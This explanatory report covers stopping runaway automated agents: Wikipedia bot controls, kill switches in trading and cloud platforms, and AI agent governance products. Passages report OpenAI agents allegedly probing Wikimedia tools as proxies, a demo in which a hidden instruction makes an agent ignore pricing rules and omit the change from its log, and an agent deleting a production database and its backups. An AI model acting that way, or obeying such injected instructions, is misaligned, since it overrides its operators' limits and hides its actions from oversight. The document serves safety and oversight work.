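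The foundation also hosts Etherpad, a public note-taking tool. Some agents tried to use it as a proxy and failed, and others left notes there about their tasks. The foundation found no evidence that agents had coordinated through its systems or that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The traffic was probably more disruptive than the edits. The agents crawled millions of pages, made millions of automated requests for data, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikimedia's shared database. The foundation said this may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May.

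NDTV's *Wikipedia Operator Says OpenAI's Rogue Agents Possibly Tied To Data Service Disruption* quoted OpenAI as saying it appreciated the detailed findings and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. But OpenAI had not independently verified that its agents contributed to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

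Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reported that the foundation began investigating after news that allegedly rogue agents had tried to break into other websites, not after an alarm on Wikipedia. Its findings came out on 5 October, almost five months after the outage. An outage is easy to notice, but working out which agents were involved, if any, may take much longer.

The foundation said that attributing the activity was difficult, although its statement does not explain how it linked the agents to OpenAI. In an earlier presentation, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, foundation staff members Petrillo and Müller said that automated users are hard to tell apart and that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot". Some crawlers also disguise their identity. An approved Wikipedia bot has its own account and a named operator, but this helps only with operators who follow the rules.

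Heavy automated traffic is also normal on these sites. Petrillo and Müller reported that bots accounted for 65% of the most expensive traffic and 35% of page views. People often read the same popular pages, which the foundation can serve from copies stored in several places. Crawlers visit obscure pages too, so more of their requests reach the main data centres and cost more to answer. A new group of agents may not stand out among so much automated traffic.

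Petrillo and Müller noted that big companies don't always know what traffic they generate, because several teams may collect the same data separately. If the foundation restricts automated access in general, it may also block researchers and others who have done nothing wrong. The foundation wants AI companies to make their agents easy for non-profit sites to identify, so those sites can decide how the agents may use their services.

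### Why better monitoring can make failures look more common

Companies face a related problem in measuring how often their own agents fail, because they can report only the failures they have noticed. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) surveyed 2,527 enterprise decision-makers in ten countries about AI agents that communicate with customers. Some respondents may work for the same company. Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

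Among organisations that had put such an agent into use, 74% had shut one down or rolled one back. Rolling back here means withdrawing the agent or returning to an earlier version, not reversing its changes. Only 62% of the organisations surveyed had an agent in use, so a little under half of the whole group had done so. The 74% figure is sometimes misquoted as a share of all large enterprises.

Among organisations that described their safeguards as fully mature, the share was 81%. The safeguards may not work, but better monitoring could also produce this result. Suppose that 90% of companies in each of two groups have an agent with a serious fault. If the first group notices 90% of these faults and the second notices 80%, and every company that notices a fault withdraws its agent, the withdrawal rates will be 81% and 72%, even though the agents are equally unreliable in both groups.

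Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, favours this explanation, saying in *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* that the most advanced organisations were "seeing failures sooner". The survey offers some indirect support, since 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. The technical leaders may have known about more of the failures.

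Companies with mature safeguards may also run more agents, which gives them more chances of a failure. Some may have strengthened their safeguards because an agent had already failed, and others may withdraw agents over smaller faults. The published percentages do not distinguish between these explanations, and the companies rated the maturity of their own safeguards.

Sinch also concluded that satisfaction with communications infrastructure was the best predictor of success with AI agents. It based this on a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and companies' confidence in their deployments, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. But Sinch also found that confidence was not associated with fewer failures. Among respondents, 90% said they were confident in their readiness, and 75% of the confident ones with agents already in use had been through a rollback.

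## How is a bot stopped on a wiki?

Suppose an editor checks the category bot's contributions and finds 2,200 edits removing live categories. The editor could stop the bot in several ways, which differ mainly in what enforces them. One is a stop page, a wiki page that other users can change to halt a bot, but it works only if the operator programmed the bot to check the page and obey it. Another is a block, which works regardless of the bot's code because the wiki's software rejects edits from a blocked account.

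The table lists the stops available on the English-language Wikipedia, roughly from narrowest to widest.

| Stop | Who can use it | What enforces it | When it takes effect | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion template | Anyone who can edit the page | The bot's code | When the bot next reads that page | Edits to all other pages |
| Stop page or button | Any editor, unless the page is protected | The bot's code | At the bot's next check | Tasks that the switch doesn't cover |
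| Maxlag | The operator, in advance | The server, if the bot's code asks for it | When the servers fall behind | Everything, once the servers catch up |
| Partial block | An administrator | The wiki software | At the next attempted edit | Edits outside the blocked pages |
| Sitewide block | An administrator | The wiki software | At the next attempted edit | The program itself, and its edits on other wikis |
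| Removal of approval or the bot flag | The community, after a discussion | Nothing, unless someone also blocks the bot | After the discussion | All of the bot's edits |

### Keeping a bot off one page

An exclusion template is a short piece of code that an editor adds to a page to keep bots away. One version excludes every bot, and another takes a list of bots to allow or exclude. According to The Signpost (2013), Geiger credited the version that excludes every bot to Wikipedia editor Richard Farmbrough.

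Bots don't have to observe the template. On Wikimedia Commons, a shared media library, *Template:Bots* explains that whether a bot does so depends on its functions, its owner and the terms of its approval. Two common tools for running bots, Pywikibot and AWB, recognise the template, but both let the operator ignore it. mwbot, a software library for writing bots, includes a function that looks for the template and returns "true" if the bot may edit the page. The function doesn't block edits itself, so the bot's code has to call it and act on the result.

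Exclusion templates can work well for a bot that edits only a few pages. One of MajavahBot's tasks is tidying the page where people report mistakes made by edit filters. On Wikipedia's *User:MajavahBot*, the operator suggests excluding the bot from that page and its archives if the task goes wrong. But the category bot edits thousands of articles, so a template on the Portuguese village's article would protect only that article.

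### Stop pages and buttons

A stop page can halt a single task or a whole bot. As of May 2024, Wikipedia's *User:cyberbot I* listed 16 tasks, such as cleaning out practice pages every hour and updating statistics about administrators, and let people control each one separately. When one task malfunctions, people should switch off only that task and leave the operator a message. If they don't know which task is at fault, they should use the emergency switch, which turns off the entire bot.

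Cyberbot I also works on other wikis, where its tasks have their own local control pages. But the bot accepts instructions about those tasks only from its page on the English Wikipedia, and it follows them within 60 seconds. If an editor changes a local page instead, for example to switch a task off, the bot reverts the change.

Wikipedia's bot policy describes such controls as useful in some circumstances but does not require them, whereas the Guild Wars Wiki requires that every user be able to pause a bot. Operators can ask for their stop page to be protected, which limits who can change it. This prevents vandals from turning off a useful bot, but if only administrators can change the page, an ordinary editor has to find an administrator to stop the bot, just as they would to have it blocked.

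The check itself needs only a few lines of code. Here is a simple version for a bot that makes no more than 20 edits a minute:

```
for each article in the work list:
    status = text of the stop page, read afresh
    if the read failed, or status is not "run":
        tell the operator
        exit
    make the edit
    wait 3 seconds
```

If someone replaces the word "run" on the page with anything else, the bot exits before its next edit. If the bot had already checked the page before the change, it can make at most one more edit first. The new setting stays on the page, so a bot that restarts on a schedule will read it and exit again.

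Some operators might prefer to check once per batch, which saves many requests to the wiki. With batches of 500, a bot making 20 edits a minute would check every 25 minutes. After someone changed the stop page, it would make about 250 more edits on average, and almost 500 if the change came just after a check. The bot in the 2008 complaint on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page made about eight edits a minute, so with batches of 500 it could have kept running for up to an hour after someone told it to stop. Checking once a minute is a reasonable compromise because it limits a bot at the usual maximum speed to about 20 further edits.

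The operator also has to decide what happens if the bot can't read the page. The code above treats a failed read as an order to stop. If the operator had instead written "if status is 'stop', exit", a failed read would leave the status empty and the bot would keep editing. It would also keep editing if someone typed "STOP!!" or deleted the page.

If a bot stops after every failed attempt to read its stop page, a brief network fault can halt a healthy bot until its operator returns. The bot could instead retry several times before exiting, as long as it makes no edits in the meantime. The choice matters most when the bot can still edit but can't read its stop page, and hardly matters when the whole wiki is down, because the bot can't edit then anyway.

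Even a well-written check may fail if the bug is elsewhere in the program. If the program gets stuck saving the same article repeatedly, it never returns to the line that reads the stop page. An operator might also start an old copy of the program that predates the check. In both cases, someone has to block the bot.

### Slowing down when the servers are busy

Wikimedia keeps copies of its databases on several servers, and a high rate of edits can cause the copies to fall behind. MediaWiki's *Manual:Maxlag parameter* describes how bots can pause when this happens. With each request, the bot sends a number called maxlag, normally 5. If the most delayed copy is more than 5 seconds behind, the server refuses the request, and the bot should wait at least 5 seconds before trying again. The developers give people priority at busy times because rejecting a person's edit wastes that person's time.

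An editor can't use maxlag to stop a particular bot. The category bot would pause while the servers were busy, then resume removing live categories. The server also applies the limit only to requests that include a maxlag value, so a bot that leaves it out can keep going.

In spring 2026, this caused bots that respected maxlag to stop repeatedly on Wikidata while other automated edits continued. The problem started around 25 March, according to a discussion on Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's developers track software problems. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* describes a test on 29 March in which Pywikibot waited and retried 15 times, then gave up after about two and a half minutes.

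A participant helping to monitor the system explained that Wikidata starts slowing such bots when its search service, the Wikidata Query Service, stays more than ten minutes behind the database. The service had been under heavy load since 2 April. Several users were straining it at once, and the automatic remedies had not been enough.

Meanwhile, an editor importing data through QuickStatements, a bulk-editing tool, made more than 200,000 edits a day on two days. Another participant said that bots editing so fast while the delay stayed high were clearly violating the bot policy and should be blocked. The editor had thought the tool respected maxlag automatically.

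The tool's developer said that it used a different interface, which did not support maxlag directly and allowed each user 90 edits a minute. The server could still send the tool recommended waiting times, some as long as six hours, but in January the developer had changed the tool to ignore them and instead wait longer after each refusal. The 90-edit limit may not have applied to everyone, since the 203,000 edits on the busiest day average about 141 a minute.

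It is unclear whether the imports caused the delay. The delay later fell from 51 minutes to about 5 seconds, then rose above 8 minutes on a day when people were using the tool only lightly. The participant who reported this thought the tool was probably unrelated to the problem. The delay still caused trouble for operators who followed the rules. One said that their bots were crashing regularly and that people were asking them to fix the bots, which were only obeying maxlag.

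Participants in another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator pointed out that maxlag is a hard limit. Bots can't detect when they are close to it, so they continue at full speed until everything has to stop. One proposal was to slow them down gradually instead.

### What each kind of block stops

A partial block prevents an account from editing up to 10 named pages, or any number of namespaces, which are classes of pages such as articles or user pages. Wikimedia Commons' *Partial blocks* suggests using one for an approved bot that is temporarily malfunctioning, so its other tasks can continue.

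The limit of 10 pages is far too low for the category bot, but an administrator could block it from all articles and still let it update a report in its own user pages. This would also stop any useful work it did on articles. Administrators can't block an account only from creating new pages or only from editing articles in a certain category, so to stop a bot like Anybot from creating bad articles, they would have to block it from editing any article.

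A sitewide block is the default. According to Wikipedia's blocking policy, as of April 2024, it prevents the account from editing any page except, in most cases, its own talk page. The program may still run on the operator's server, where it can read pages and send edits that the wiki rejects. The operator has to shut it down separately.

The block also applies to only one wiki. If an administrator on the English Wikipedia blocked cyberbot I, the bot could continue its tasks on Commons and the Simple English Wikipedia. Stewards, who can act across Wikimedia's wikis, can lock an account so that nobody can log in to it on any of them. A whole wiki can also go into read-only mode, which stops edits by people as well as bots.

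Removing a bot's approval or flag doesn't stop a running program, and it usually takes much longer than a block. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an inactive bot loses its approval only if both the bot and its operator have done nothing for two years, and after a week's notice. In May 2024, volunteers started this process for Thehelpfulbot, which had last edited in December 2012 but whose operator had been active until March 2022.

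### Why administrators turn off the automatic IP block

When an administrator blocks an account, the software by default also blocks the IP address the account last used and any other address from which it tries to edit. An IP address identifies a computer or network on the internet. This automatic block, or autoblock, is useful against a vandal who might return under another name.

However, many unrelated bots may share one address. MajavahBot, for example, runs on Toolforge, a hosting service that Wikimedia provides for volunteers' tools. If an administrator blocked MajavahBot with the default settings, other bots on Toolforge that were working properly could lose the ability to edit. An autoblock could also affect an operator who shares an address with the bot, just when they need to discuss the problem with other editors.

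Wikipedia's blocking policy advises administrators to switch off the autoblock for malfunctioning bots, so that the block stops the named account without affecting others at the same address. This is called a soft block. MajavahBot's operator has put a reminder on the bot's user page, which is sensible because an administrator dealing with an urgent fault could easily overlook the setting.

A soft block may not stop a bot that gets logged out. If the program keeps editing without an account, the wiki treats it as an anonymous user at an unblocked address. Operators can prevent this with assertion, a setting that makes an edit fail unless the bot is logged in. Wikipedia's bot policy requires assertion for new bots and for any bot that has previously edited while logged out. If nobody can tell which bot is making the edits, an administrator may have to block the address.

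### Which stop to try first

If a bot is causing significant problems, or its operator hasn't replied to a complaint and the problem continues, Wikipedia's bot policy recommends trying the stop button first and then discussing the fault with the operator. If there is no stop button, or the matter is urgent, editors should go to the administrators' noticeboard and ask for the bot to be blocked.

This order makes sense because the quickest stop usually does the least harm to the bot's other work. Suppose the category bot starts making mistakes at 3:00 and an editor notices at 4:50, after 2,200 faulty edits. If the editor uses a stop page within a minute, the total is about 2,220. If the bot has no stop page and an administrator blocks it at 5:00, the total is 2,400. If the editor writes to the operator and waits until the operator wakes up at 8:00, the total is 6,000.

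The editor can speed up a block by linking to the bot's contributions and explaining what is wrong with a few of them. Administrators have to understand the situation before acting, and nobody can require them to place a block. The editor may also find an administrator on a chat channel that Wikipedians use. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, that administrator should normally send the editor to the noticeboard, unless the case is urgent and no reasonable administrator could object to an immediate block.

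Administrators can block a bot without first warning its operator. The policy allows them to block a bot that only appears to be malfunctioning, although it generally advises against blocking when in doubt. For bots, I think the permission to block should usually take precedence over that advice.

Blocking a bot by mistake delays some routine work until someone lifts the block, but a malfunctioning bot running at the usual maximum speed can damage 300 articles if the block comes 15 minutes late.

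### When a block is unnecessary, and when it ends

Administrators use blocks to prevent further damage, not to punish. They have reason to block a bot that is idle now but will run again at three the next morning, but not one that has finished its run and won't start again, however bad its edits were.

A promise from the operator may be enough. At 13:11 UTC on 3 January 2024, an editor complained on Wikipedia's *Bots/Noticeboard* about someone who had made more than 10,000 automated edits without approval. The edits came from a person's account, not an approved bot, but the same reasoning applies. At 20:40 the next day, another editor noted that the automated edits were continuing and called it an easy case for a block.

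Five minutes later, someone left the person a warning, which the person deleted. At 01:56 on 5 January, an editor asked them to promise to make no more such edits without approval, and they agreed three minutes later. The promise came almost 37 hours after the complaint, but only about five hours after someone pointed out that the edits were continuing. In April, editors were still trying to decide what to do about the earlier edits.

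A promise wouldn't help with the category bot while its operator was asleep, so an administrator would probably block it indefinitely, meaning without a set end date. An indefinite block suits a bug better than a 24-hour one, though it sounds harsher, because nobody knows how long the repair will take. If a 24-hour block expired before the operator had fixed the code, the bot could start removing categories again.

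Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators should unblock a bot once it is repaired, but the policy includes no test for deciding when it is. The category bot's operator might find that the program had treated every failed lookup as proof that a category was deleted. They could fix this, try a few edits on a test page from their own account, and explain the change when requesting an unblock. The administrator could then ask for a short supervised run, similar to the trial before approval.

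The operator can't lift the block themselves, even if they are an administrator. Someone else has to review the request and should normally try to contact the administrator who placed the block. That administrator may be asleep when the fix is ready, so it helps if they wrote in the block notice that any administrator could lift the block after the repair.

Before anyone unblocks the bot, the operator should make sure that the old program is no longer running. A blocked bot may keep trying to edit, and if the old program is still running when the block ends, it will immediately start removing live categories again.

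## How do stock markets and cloud platforms stop runaway software?

An old program that someone forgot to remove also caused one of the best-documented failures in a stock market. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to exchanges in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The order settled the case, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

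### How Knight Capital lost control

Knight used a program called SMARS to send its customers' orders to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might split the order into ten orders of 100 shares each. An older part of SMARS, called Power Peg, counted the shares bought so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the company moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

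In July 2012 Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight did not require a second person to check.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about a SMARS error, "Power Peg disabled". The first arrived at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

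When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so in the example above it would have kept buying 100 shares at a time after the customer already had 1,000. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of almost 19,000 trades per order.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts as soon as the market opened. But the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and its technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading.

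One attempted repair made things worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, and the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. The fault had affected about one in eight flagged orders, assuming orders were spread evenly, and it now affected all of them. The repair failed because the previous version contained the fault, though returning to the previous version is often a sensible response to a bad update. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the faulty orders even if nobody knew the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

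Stopping the category bot sooner would have prevented little of the damage, because most of it happened before anyone noticed. At Knight, people saw almost immediately that something was wrong, and most of the damage happened while they were trying to stop the software. If they had stopped it in half the time, they might have prevented about half of the bad trades.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the position built up, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. By the end, Knight had about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, their combined value would have passed the limit in about one second.

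### Limits that work before anyone notices

Automatic limits on orders can stop a malfunctioning agent before a person notices the fault. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have such limits. Their controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset capital or credit thresholds for each customer and for the broker as a whole (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Brokers must also have controls against duplicate orders and orders with an erroneous price or size.

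These controls are called pre-trade limits because they check an order before it reaches the exchange. Their position in the chain of programs matters. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but did not adequately check the orders SMARS sent out. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. That check would only have had to detect that SMARS was trying to buy far more than the 1,000 shares a customer had asked for, so no one would have needed to foresee the problem with Power Peg.

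Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. After the 2012 failure, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

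Brokers can have limits in place that do not work. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable capital thresholds or exclude certain types of order from their price controls, and others that rely on an outside supplier's controls without understanding how they work. The SEC requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, so a broker that buys them from a supplier is still responsible for them.

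### Europe's kill function

European rules also require a kill switch, a control prepared in advance that immediately halts an agent or one of its functions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the exchanges and other venues where they trade.

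ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a firm to combine switches and procedures across different systems instead of using a single button. But a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

The kill function cancels only orders that have not yet resulted in trades. Completed trades stand unless an exchange cancels them, and a program that is still running may send new orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the positions it leaves behind without disrupting the market. If Knight had cancelled its open orders and shut down SMARS after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million in positions, assuming they had grown steadily.

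RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch off after it has repeated a trading strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. This is similar to having a wiki bot pause after every 500 edits, except that the regulation makes the pause compulsory.

The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk control team must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Knight's SMARS averaged about 7,400 trades every five seconds, so even a prompt alert works best alongside an automatic limit.

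In February 2026, ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) gave national regulators further guidance. It followed a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls that regulators carried out after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. The review found that most firms had such controls, but their practices often differed and were not always robust.

In the non-binding briefing, ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch logic. It also advises firms that use an outside supplier's algorithm to make sure they can suspend it without the supplier's consent or help. Otherwise, a firm might have to wait for the supplier before it could stop a runaway algorithm.

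### When an exchange stops trading

Exchanges can also use trading halts, or circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone in one stock or a whole market when prices move too far. On four days in March 2020, for example, US exchanges paused share trading for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 index fell by 7%. Alarm about the pandemic caused the falls, not faulty software. A halt based on prices can respond to a fault that nobody foresaw, but it also stops agents that are working properly, as read-only mode does on a wiki.

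A serious malfunction may also fail to trigger a halt. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 affected stocks, and 37 of those 75 moved by more than 10%. A halt triggered by a 10% move might therefore have left SMARS trading most of the 154 stocks. RTS 6 requires firms to have alerts that show when their algorithms have triggered a circuit breaker, since a firm may need to stop its own program before trading resumes.

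Exchanges can also target a single member. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders themselves. They may do so when the member asks for help because a technical problem prevents it from deleting the orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension by the exchange or a regulator. Like a block on a wiki, this control doesn't depend on the faulty program, and other members can keep trading.

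### How two programs emptied a record at AWS

Cloud platforms use automated agents to run their own services. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), one such system maintains the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service. These records map the service's name to the network addresses of the machines that provide it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two copies of a program in this system interfered with each other.

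One program, the DNS Planner, regularly produces a new plan for directing traffic to DynamoDB. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put these plans into effect. Having three copies allows the work to continue if one fails. On the night of 19 October 2025, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
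2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor then replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by this time.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were much older than its own, including the one that the first Enactor had just applied.

This removed every address from the record for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. It also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system. Programmers call this fault a race condition, because the result depends on which program acts first.

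A kill switch could have done little once the record was empty, because the damage came from one deletion and the automation was already stuck. Engineers identified the problem with the DNS records after 50 minutes and restored them after a little over two and a half hours. AWS then disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide while it fixed the race condition, and the shutdown prevented them from causing another deletion elsewhere.

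During the outage, engineers also turned off a narrower piece of automation. AWS's load balancers distribute traffic among machines and automatically remove those that fail health checks. Delays in sending network settings to new machines caused some healthy machines to fail these checks, so the load balancers removed capacity that customers needed. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers disabled the automatic removal at 9:36, and the healthy machines returned to service.

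AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this situation. Like a broker's capital threshold, the limit would contain the damage even before anyone noticed it. Engineers turned off the automatic response 2 hours and 44 minutes after detecting the problem, and a limit could have protected capacity throughout that time.

### Why Google's off switch did not end the outage

Google Cloud had prepared an off switch before its outage in June 2025. The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. According to Google's incident report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google added a feature to Service Control on 29 May, along with a "red button" that could turn off the part of the program that used the feature.

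On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered Service Control's database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Google had tested the code by installing it region by region, but no policy during that period had caused the faulty part to run.

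Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had identified the cause within 10. The red button was ready after about 25 minutes, and they had applied it everywhere within 40. The order to stop therefore took about 15 minutes to spread, while the bad data had spread in seconds. Sending such orders faster is also risky, because a faulty switch can spread a new fault just as quickly, as happened at Cloudflare in December 2025.

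Smaller regions began to recover first. In us-central1, one of the largest, many copies of Service Control restarted and overloaded the database they all relied on. Each copy should have waited a random and increasingly long time between attempts, a method called randomised exponential backoff, but Google had not implemented this properly. If 1,000 programs each send one request in the same second, the database has to handle all 1,000 at once, but spreading the requests over five minutes reduces the load to three or four a second.

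Google slowed the restarts and directed some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, about three-quarters of it after engineers had finished applying the off switch. Google (2025) said in a preliminary report that it had mitigated the outage in every other region by 12:48, about two hours after the start.

AWS had a similar problem after it restored DynamoDB. The system that manages its servers had to reconnect with so many of them that the attempts timed out before it could finish, which created more work. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited incoming requests and restarted selected parts of the system. Both cases suggest that designers of a kill switch should also plan how to restart safely, especially when thousands of programs depend on the same database.

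### Where to put a switch

A kill switch can be built into the agent, the resource the agent changes, or a gateway, which is a program that the agent's actions must pass through to reach the resource. The switch's location determines whether it still works when the agent's code is faulty.

| Location | Example | Does it need the agent's cooperation? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | A bot that checks a stop page | Yes | A program stuck in a loop, or an old copy without the check |
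| A gateway | A broker's pre-trade limits | No | Actions that take another route |
| The resource | A block on a wiki, or an exchange cancelling a member's orders | No | The agent's actions in other systems |

A gateway can add up an agent's actions across several resources. Suppose a broker can afford to risk $100 million and an agent places $15 million of orders on each of ten exchanges. The orders may not look alarming to any one exchange, but a gateway can detect that they total $150 million and refuse orders beyond the $100 million limit.

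The disadvantage is that everyone may depend on the same gateway. When Service Control, a gateway for Google's cloud services, crashed, working services behind it also became unavailable to customers. The outage also disabled the system Google used to report outages, and the first public report appeared about an hour late. A kill switch that runs on the system it is supposed to stop could fail in the same way. This is a reason to have stops in more than one place, with at least one that does not depend on the agent or its usual gateway.

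### How far an order to stop reaches

When someone presses a kill switch, an agent may have some actions finished, some in progress and others waiting. The EU's kill function cancels the waiting ones, which are unexecuted orders. For software agents in companies, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes checks at seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. The last chance to stop an action without having to offset its effects comes just before the agent's request leaves for the outside system, while a gateway can still drop the request.

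The switch also has to reach every running copy of the agent. If a company withdraws an agent's permission to use a customer database, and the database checks a central list of permissions at every request, the agent loses access at its next attempt. But many systems use temporary passes that the database can verify without consulting the list. If a pass lasts an hour and the database checks only its expiry time, the agent may keep using the database for up to an hour after someone presses the switch. A shorter pass reduces this delay, but the agent then has to renew it more often and can halt if the renewal service fails.

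The switch must stop the faulty agent without stopping everything else, which requires records that connect each action to the agent responsible. RTS 6 requires trading firms to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. Knight's staff had trouble finding the source of the growing position because one account mixed several kinds of trades. If a company runs 50 agents under the same login, the resource may have to stop all 50 to stop one.

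### What to do when contact is lost

An agent that can't reach the system authorising its actions must either stop or continue, as must a wiki bot that can't read its stop page. Engineers call stopping "failing closed" and continuing "failing open". Tallam recommends failing closed, so that an action does not go ahead if any required check is unavailable.

After its outage, Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that customers' requests could still go through if one of its checks failed. Whether a check should fail open depends on the risk. If a quota check does, some customers may temporarily use more than their share of a service, but if the check on an agent's permission to delete files does, the company may lose data. It would make sense for an agent to keep reading files during a loss of contact but wait before deleting any.

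Stopping can also be the wrong default. AWS's load balancers removed some working machines because they had failed health checks. A design that fails closed therefore needs a limit on how much it can shut down at once, particularly if many machines can lose contact for the same reason.

### How often to test it

A kill switch can stop working without anyone noticing, because people seldom use it. Power Peg's counter served as an automatic stop, but Knight did not test it in the seven years after the 2005 change. RTS 6 requires firms to run yearly tests of their arrangements for handling disruptions, including those for shutting down an algorithm. Firms must also test whether their systems and controls can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. This second test matters because an agent is most likely to need stopping when it is sending far more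 requests than usual.

If a firm tests its switch only once a year, an update that breaks it a month after a successful test may leave the firm without a working switch for 11 months. Testing after every relevant update, as ESMA suggests firms consider, would find the fault sooner. The test should include restarting, since that was the slowest part of Google's recovery.

Preparing a switch in advance also saves time during a failure. In *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), the software blogger paddo points out that adding a kill switch during an outage requires installing new software, which may be what engineers are trying to avoid. Google's red button was there from the start, but after finding the cause, engineers still needed about 15 minutes before they could begin to apply it. A regular drill might have revealed this delay.

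### Kill switches for companies' AI agents

Software companies now sell kill switches for AI agents. ServiceNow, which makes software for managing company workflows, offers one in its AI Control Tower product. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, ServiceNow says the product can pause, redirect or stop any agent in an organisation with a single action. It also finds and lists the organisation's agents, including those that run on other companies' platforms.

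In May 2026, ServiceNow's president, Amit Zavery, demonstrated the switch at a company conference. A simulated alert showed that an agent had received a hidden instruction to ignore pricing rules, set shipping to $1 and leave the change out of its log. When Zavery pressed a button, the product withdrew the agent's permissions, traced its actions across the systems it had used and opened a security incident.

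The demonstration showed what the switch is designed to do, but not how well it works in a real incident. ServiceNow chose the fault and supplied the alert, so the audience could not see how long the product would take to detect a problem nobody had prepared for. AWS's and Google's incident reports are more informative because they give times for detection, stopping and recovery, including the parts that went badly. These are also the companies' own accounts, but a company has more reason to stage a successful demonstration than to invent a failure.

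Withdrawing permissions through such a product might stop new actions but leave a long database operation running. An agent that the product had not found, or one that used a separate login, might also continue. If the agent had already accepted 500 orders with $1 shipping, someone would have to decide what to do about them. A customer could check for these problems by running a harmless test agent at high speed, pressing the button without warning the operators, and counting what the agent did afterwards.

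Tallam's proposal offers some evidence that checking actions in advance need not be slow. In a test of its central component, each decision took less than 10 microseconds, or a hundred-thousandth of a second. Tallam leaves testing the whole system with working agents to future research. A check that requires a person's approval would also take much longer.

ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, introduced the product with the story of an AI agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. A kill switch that depends on a person would probably have been too late, because someone would have had to receive an alert, understand it and press the button before the deletion finished. Denying the agent permission to delete backups would have protected them even if nobody was watching.

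## What harm can stopping an agent do?

Stopping an agent also ends its useful work, and people may not be able to replace that work quickly. ClueBot NG, a bot that reverts vandalism on the English Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments to show what happened to vandalism without the bot.

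### What happened when ClueBot NG went down

The researchers measured how quickly bots, people using semi-automated tools and people working by hand reviewed edits. While ClueBot NG was down, damaging edits took almost twice as long to revert.

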